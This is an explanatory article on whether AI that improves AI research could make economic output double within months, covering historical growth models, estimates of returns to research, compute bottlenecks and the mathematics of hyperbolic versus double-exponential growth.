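# Intelligence explosion and economic growth: could the economy double in months, and who would gain?

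## What would it mean for an economy to double in months?

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces from one year to the next. In the most advanced economies, usually represented by the United States, production per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found no sign that the pace was quickening. Some researchers think that if artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to do the research that improves AI, and later most other work too, growth might speed up until the whole economy doubled in a year or even a few months. Others expect growth to stay close to its usual range because machines cannot do some jobs or because things take time to build. Wages, taxes and public budgets would look very different if the economy grew by 200 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

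### Output, growth rates and doubling times

An economy's output is the goods and services it produces in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, adds these up at market prices, and gross world product is the total for all countries. Physical output, the quantity of things made, can grow at a different rate from GDP because GDP weights each good by its price. For example, a tenfold rise in the production of something very cheap barely raises GDP.

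Economists explain output by the inputs that go into it. Labour is the work people do, and capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. Productivity is output per unit of input, such as an hour of work, and it rises when people find better ways of doing things. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital and land. The labour share can fall while wages rise if other incomes rise faster.

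Growth compounds. At an annual growth rate *g*, written as a fraction, output multiplies by 1 + *g* every year, and so

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years (0.693 ÷ 0.0198). An economy that doubles every *m* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*m*) in a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
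|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 300% (a fourfold year) | 6 months | about 1 million |
| 1,500% (a sixteenfold year) | 3 months | about 1 trillion |

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*), which was fast by historical standards. An economy growing at 2 percent a year takes two centuries to grow about fiftyfold, but if it doubled every six months, it would take just under three years. The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is far lower, at 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate.

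The meaning depends on what is doubling. AI software efficiency, the number of robots, physical output and GDP each have their own doubling time. Software efficiency could double in months while GDP still took decades.

### Three kinds of growth curve

A quantity with a constant doubling time grows exponentially. Much of the argument about AI concerns faster growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes two kinds of faster growth that the usual economic models don't separate. Under double-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity is finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

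| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Double-exponential | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | infinite |

The exponential row doubles at each step, and the double-exponential row squares at each step. The hyperbolic row follows the formula 10 ÷ (5 − *t*), where *t* is the time step. Its first doubling takes 2.5 steps, the next 1.25 and the next 0.625, and it doubles infinitely many times before step 5. For most of its length it looks the slowest of the three, so a hyperbolic process is easy to mistake for a slow one.

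The three curves differ in how the growth rate depends on size. In an exponential, the rate is the same at every size. In a double exponential, it rises only slowly, with the logarithm of size. In a hyperbola, it rises with size to some power *B* greater than zero, and the time left before infinity is 1 ÷ (*B* × *g*), where *g* is the current growth rate. With *B* = 1 and growth of 2 percent a year, that is 50 years. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Some limit that the equation leaves out must take over before that date, but the curve may describe growth very well until it does.

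### Good's argument, and what it leaves out

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would end up far behind.

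An intelligence explosion requires each machine to improve on its predecessor by enough, and soon enough, for progress to speed up instead of petering out, and the definition alone cannot guarantee that. Ord therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to the research that makes better AI, including cases where people still do nearly all of the work and cases where the gains peter out. He reserves "intelligence explosion" for the special case in which capabilities rise at an accelerating rate. Recent mathematical models of an intelligence explosion mostly track something more modest, which is how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing. Ord calls runaway growth in that quantity a "labour explosion", since it amounts to having more workers who are no cleverer than before.

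Better designs become goods only after someone has built the factories, found the materials and run the trials, and Good's premises do not cover those steps. AI capabilities could therefore improve rapidly while GDP grew at 4 percent. GDP could also grow explosively without machines smarter than the people they replace. Davidson points out that standard growth models typically give explosive growth when they are altered so that capital can replace labour very effectively, because more capital makes more output, which pays for more capital.

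### Has growth sped up before?

A growth rate of 30 percent would be unprecedented, but growth rates have risen sharply before. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the biologist Joel Cohen explained in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), and the fit had an error of five and a half years either way. The curve itself was serious. World population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved.

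Von Foerster and colleagues offered a curve but no economic explanation for it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism based on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that the available technology limits how many people the land can feed, so any improvement in technology eventually leads to more people at the same low standard of living. The second is that every person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists.

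If land is fixed, output per head is *A* × *p*^(α−1), where *A* is technology, *p* is population, and α, a number below one, measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. Because α is below one, output per head falls as more people share the land. If births and deaths keep output per head at subsistence, population grows at the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − α). If more people have proportionally more ideas, technology grows at the rate *c* × *p*, where *c* is the inventiveness of one person. Population then grows at the rate *c* × *p* ÷ (1 − α). This rate is proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic case with *B* = 1.

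Kremer's figures roughly fit this. World population was about 170 million in the year 1 and growing by 0.06 percent a year. In 1650 it was 545 million and growing by 0.23 percent, and in 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2 percent. Across the whole series, growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer also compared regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years, and found that technology progressed faster in those with more land, and so more people at the start.

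Roodman uses a small example to show why output has to improve technology for growth to be faster than exponential. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Each generation, every stock grows by an amount equal to that generation's output, so the stocks first go from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation adds 4 to each stock, making 6, and output rises to 36. One generation later, output is 1,764. If technology stays at its first level, output instead goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

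### Why the loop broke

For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. This loop broke when more output stopped leading to more people. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population can grow only so fast, because people can raise only so many children. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per head starts to rise. Extra income at first means more surviving children, but at higher incomes parents have fewer, because their time is worth more and they spend more on each child's education. This fall in births as countries grow richer is called the demographic transition, and in the model the acceleration of technological progress eventually causes it.

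Davidson dates the break to about 1880. After that, more output no longer produced more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate, with a rising number of researchers roughly offsetting the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson infers that the loop could resume if AI systems can replace people in both production and research, because more output could then buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so raise output again. This inference depends on the claim that the loop caused the earlier acceleration, and the record behind that claim is very patchy.

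### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. But when Roodman gave the model only the data up to 1700 and ran it forward, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above what the earlier data implied, while all four data points since 1990 were below what the model predicted. The nineteenth century therefore looks like more than a small deviation from a smooth curve, and recent growth has been slower than the curve requires. Roodman does not trust the date, but takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could spike or plunge.

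*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models much the same record as a series of distinct modes, each with its own steady growth rate. In Hanson's preferred version, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, while the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. The jumps between modes cut the doubling time by factors of roughly 150 to 240. If a similar jump happened again, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

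There is little reason to trust that number. It comes from three jumps, and the first, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human numbers, is barely an economic change. The 6.3-year doubling time has not been observed either. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and in the model the gap exists because a transition is still under way. An alternative version of the model, which fits the data nearly as well, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

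Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned the data. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological data also showed no clear sign of hyperbolic growth. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains that at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend does.

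The apparent acceleration in the ancient part of Kremer's table depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in the year 1. In the table, population doubled about every 1,850 years as it grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, then about every 1,130 years until it reached 425 million in 1500. But nobody knows the population in the year 1 precisely enough to rule out a figure half as large again, 255 million. With that figure, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which would mean that growth slowed down.

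The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted most of this but still favoured continuous acceleration. He argued that bad data is no more evidence against a smooth curve than for it, and that a model with separate jumps should fit better whether or not it is true, because it has more adjustable numbers. He also noted that in the one period with decent data, from 1500 onward, growth kept accelerating for centuries, a pattern that three exponentials fit very badly. These are fair points, though that acceleration fits a single long transition about as well as it fits a hyperbola.

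Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the early eras are poor, and we may never know whether growth followed a smooth curve or a series of jumps. Karnofsky observes in *A note on historical economic growth* that if the Industrial Revolution was a jump to a new mode of growth, we can still ask whether a faster mode might follow. The choice between the two readings matters less than the argument suggests, because on both of them growth rates have risen many times over, so 120 years of steady growth are weak evidence that rates cannot rise again. Neither reading gives a usable date for the next rise, since a series of jumps has no set timing and the smooth curve depended on higher output leading to more people, which no longer happens.

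## When does AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

An equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 helps to show how much each of Good's machines must improve on the last. He wrote it to describe innovation in the whole economy:

new ideas per year = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort (for example, the number of researchers) and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time technology doubles.

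AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each such idea can be found only once.

Steady progress therefore takes more and more research. Each doubling of technology divides its growth rate by 2^β, and each doubling of research effort multiplies it by 2^λ. These effects cancel out when technology doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, *r*. When technology and research effort have both grown steadily for a long time, *r* is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

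### Putting AI in place of the researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let *A* now stand for software efficiency, which is how much work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power, or "compute". Let *K* be a fixed stock of chips. The amount of AI labour is then *K* × *A*, and putting this in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *A* = δ × *K*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

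Better software now raises the growth rate by supplying more AI researchers and lowers it by leaving them harder problems to solve. The growth rate rises with *A* only if λ exceeds β, or equivalently, if *r* exceeds one. Progress then keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as chips or people. This self-sustaining acceleration is hyperbolic, with λ − β as the exponent *B* from the previous section.

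If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 7 percent, so each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first. If λ is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last. Progress could therefore slow down even if AI took over all AI research. The equation also assumes instant feedback, so it leaves out generation time.

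### Estimates of r for software

The best software data in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The paper converts the program's gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time, and measures research effort by the number of tests run each day on Stockfish's testing platform. The best fit gives an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by that of testing (23 percent) gives 2.4 from the same data. The two estimates differ because this shortcut works only after long, steady growth.

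For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average doubling time for efficiency, which they combined with the number of people publishing in the field and loose starting assumptions about λ and β. The highest estimate, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. It is also one of the least reliable, because they took the doubling time from another paper's remark that software had helped at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware doubled in efficiency every two years.

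Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, applied the same approach to language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. They also tried the staff and compute of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In continuous growth rates, where 1.1 a year means a tripling, efficiency grew at 1.1, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They put compute at about two-thirds of research spending, and so

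*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

| Software | Measure of research effort | Estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Publishing authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishing authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | Publishing authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
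| Language models | Published papers | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | not given |

The chess range is a 95 percent interval, and the others are 90 percent intervals. Tadepalli also lists a range of 1 to 4 from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which compared how quickly efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew.

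Some estimates of *r* are above one and others are below, and errors could have made them too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill note that language models borrowed "residual connections", a way of linking the layers of a network, from computer vision, and a count of language-model papers misses that work. Research inputs probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a measure that included universities would show less growth in effort and a higher *r*.

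### More copies or better researchers?

The equation describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which better AI counts only as more copies. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Without capability gains, the tasks that only people can do delay the rest of the research, and without efficiency gains, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

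Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and acceleration can sustain itself only if both exceed one. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 and gets 1.07. The estimate for capability uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the system completes in 50 percent of attempts. Given how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 percent of the research work that AI cannot yet do. This gives estimated returns of 3.45 for capability.

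Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the result depends on efficiency growth. Progress accelerated in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, compared with none of the fifth with the slowest. Faster growth in time horizons would hardly change the result, since the capability condition usually holds already.

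### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

Most of the direct evidence comes from people's own estimates. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4-fold to twofold. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain when the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect these figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and consider the fourfold gain very likely too high. People can badly misjudge such gains, and a 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

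Other measures have also risen, but it is hard to tell how much research progress they represent. The lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

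In a test METR published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the strength of the feedback from AI progress into further AI research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains multiply only if the result exceeds one. Fast progress alone doesn't show that this threshold has been crossed, because more money or chips can also produce it. Self-improvement above the threshold may also be too slow to notice at first.

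### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption that better software simply means more copies with a chain of three measurable effects. More research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three exceeds one:

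*r* × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1.

In the simpler model, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so the last two terms multiply to one and only *r* matters.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many different tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it. The calculation uses these values:

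- **Returns to research: 1.** Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Staff and chips have also grown about threefold a year, and ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
- **Response of capabilities to efficiency: 6.5.** A model's index score rises by about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles, which is 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

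The remaining term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. This is because an extra point takes about 15 percent more efficiency, and when *r* is one, gaining that efficiency without slowing down takes about 15 percent more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain so far starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 percent, per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

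Even 9 percent is probably too high, because the fourfold gain applies only to people's work, which is one input to research. If labour counts for a third of research effort, roughly its share of spending, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3 percent a point. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

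The threshold also depends on how fast software is improving, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The table keeps research effort growing threefold a year and calculates the threshold as 1 ÷ (*r* × 6.5).

| Software efficiency gain per year | *r* | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

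All four rates come from published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The tenfold rate, from a February 2026 article by Anson Ho, covers every stage of building a model, not just the initial training. At that rate, the 9 percent estimate would already exceed the threshold. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15 percent.

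Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how research effort responds to better AI, which makes it by far the weakest input. AI companies publish little about how much compute their AI researchers use, and estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. Measures of how many research tasks agents finish, or how long those tasks would take a person, cannot replace this evidence, because the condition depends on how much total research output rises from one model to the next. A company could measure that rise directly. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would have held if Anthropic had measured a 15 percent rise in research output after switching to the newer model.

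A calculation for one company could also miss feedback that passes between companies. In Burtsev's model, every company can be below the threshold while the industry is above it. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at that company and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 units of further improvement for each unit they started with.

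### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could get rapidly better at AI research without getting better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow", and those that raise economic output "broad". Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. Broad abilities would accelerate too only if gains in software efficiency kept improving them at a similar rate, and those improvements might stop if some kinds of work lack the data needed to train AI.

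A narrow acceleration would probably favour work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. AI could improve much less at jobs where feedback is slower or less certain. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but narrow progress could spread. For instance, a system built only to improve test scores might discover a way for AI to learn new skills from very few examples.

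Progress can also run out when AI can improve only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a thousand times more efficient cuts total compute by just under half, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the remaining steps.

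### Does research need more compute as well as more thought?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would accelerate. In the notation used here, with γ as the weight of compute in research, the conditions are:

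| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and AI labour is below one, compute limits research effort no matter how much AI labour there is. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, in which case human researchers alone would already be enough. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. If the elasticity is exactly one, *r* has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is compute's share of research spending. When that share is two-thirds, *r* has to exceed three. Ho and Whitfill account for this by dividing all their estimates of *r* by three, and every result is below the adjusted threshold of one.

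Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies' response indicates how well compute and researchers can replace each other. The estimate was 2.6, which makes them good substitutes. But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

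These opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, and neither deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. It also conflicts with a later estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

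One of the two main replies to the compute objection is that the ceiling on the speed-up could be high. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 0.83 would let unlimited AI labour speed up software progress around 30-fold. Giving labour and compute equal weight reproduces that figure, but the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a ceiling of only twofold. A moderate shortage of compute could therefore permit a large burst of progress or almost none, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

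The other reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They might choose more promising ideas, or learn from a small test what would otherwise require a large one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from small tests doesn't change the conditions under which AI progress keeps speeding up, but an ability that improved along with AI would loosen the limit. The evidence on small tests is discouraging, however. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

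### Would software keep improving if compute stopped growing?

The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration assumes fixed compute, but researchers measured past software progress while compute was growing rapidly. This mismatch would not matter if a better algorithm saved the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made roughly that assumption when they estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They also tried models in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and found the effect negligible.

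Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without important innovations. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed for training by less than tenfold at small scale. Adding other studies' estimates for innovations they could not test brought the total reduction to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

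Most of the difference seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 training budgets and got a 352-fold advantage. Developers later corrected how they divide compute between larger models and more data, which added another factor of 3.7. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

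Some apparent software progress may therefore be growth in compute. Even if nobody invents anything new, Transformers trained on ever larger budgets seem to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an earlier Transformer. If compute stopped growing, this part of the trend would stop too, and estimates of *r* based on it would be too high. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that efficiency grows about 1.5-fold a year. With research effort tripling annually, that would make *r* only about 0.4.

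But a fixed budget can still be large. Leading companies already train at scales where such innovations save a lot, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that if gains depend on scale, a larger fixed budget could bring much larger improvements in capability. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the study behind it doesn't cover innovations after 2023 or the training that teaches models to reason step by step.

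Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress came mostly from algorithms that work best at large scales, but suggest that growing compute may have caused this. Companies that expected bigger compute budgets every year had good reason to look for such algorithms. If chips became scarce, AI researchers could look for algorithms that work better in small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many of these remain undiscovered. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They add that checking whether the discoveries still work in the largest models would take as much compute as training one.

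## How quickly could that feedback loop run, and what would stop it?

If *r* is above one, AI research sustains its own acceleration, and AI efficiency grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*, with *p* above one.

Here d*A*/d*t* is how fast software efficiency *A* rises, *k* is a constant, and *p* equals 1 + λ − β in the research equation. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *k* × *A*^(*p*−1). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies this rate by 2^(*p*−1), so the next doubling takes 2^−(*p*−1) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

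| Doubling | Months it takes, *p* = 1.5 | Total months | Months it takes, *p* = 1.2 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 20 | 10.4 | 22 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 26 | 9.1 | 32 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 31 | 7.9 | 39 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 34 | 6.9 | 46 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 40 | 3.4 | 70 |
| 11th | 0.4 | 40 | 3.0 | 73 |

With *p* = 1.5, the doubling time for AI efficiency (not GDP) falls to 3 months after four doublings, which take about 31 months. With *p* = 1.2, it takes ten doublings and about 70 months. In the equations, efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months when *p* is 1.5 and after 93 months when *p* is 1.2. The slower loop also needs far more room for improvement, because efficiency has to rise 1,024-fold before it doubles every 3 months, compared with 16-fold in the faster loop.

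The equation gives a single date for infinite efficiency, but discoveries arrive irregularly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as random events that become more frequent as efficiency rises. In its illustrative example, *p* is 1.39 and efficiency starts at a growth rate that would double it every 4.5 months. Without randomness, efficiency reaches infinity in about 17 months. Randomness makes that date uncertain but doesn't change the condition for acceleration. By the paper's formulas, the standard deviation is 14 percent of the expected remaining time if each improvement adds 10 percent to efficiency, and 37 percent if each one doubles it. These percentages stay the same as the date approaches, so if each improvement doubles efficiency, a forecast would typically be off by nearly four months when ten months remained, and by nearly four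 days when ten days remained.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

The power *A*^*p* is a convenient assumption, and Ord asks what happens without it. Suppose efficiency rises at a speed *f*(*A*), where *f* can be any function that stays positive. A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), and adding up all the gains from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives

*t*\* = ∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞.

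If this integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote at time *t*\*. If the integral is infinite, efficiency is finite at every date. For *k* × *A*^*p*, the integral is finite whenever *p* is above one, so every curve of this form that grows faster than exponentially also reaches infinity. (Ord writes *r* for the exponent *p*.)

That is not true of every function. Ord's counterexample is *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, which grows faster than *A*, but the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) is still infinite, so efficiency grows double-exponentially. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push the process out of that range.

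The difference would be hard to see at first. If *A* starts at 2 and first doubles in 12 months, the *A* log *A* curve completes three doublings by month 24 and seven by month 36, while the hyperbola with *p* = 1.5 completes only six by month 36. The *A* log *A* curve, which has no asymptote, would stay ahead for a little over two years after the first doubling. The hyperbola overtakes it in the 39th month, about two months before reaching infinity.

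Rising growth rates alone therefore don't show that growth is hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach infinity, though it would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year.

### The time needed to go around the loop

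All these equations assume that each gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it is fixed, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency cannot become infinite by that date, even if every generation squares the efficiency of the one before.

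An asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite period, so generation times must fall towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. The efficiency gains must also add up to infinity, but a gain of one unit per generation is enough. Larger gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

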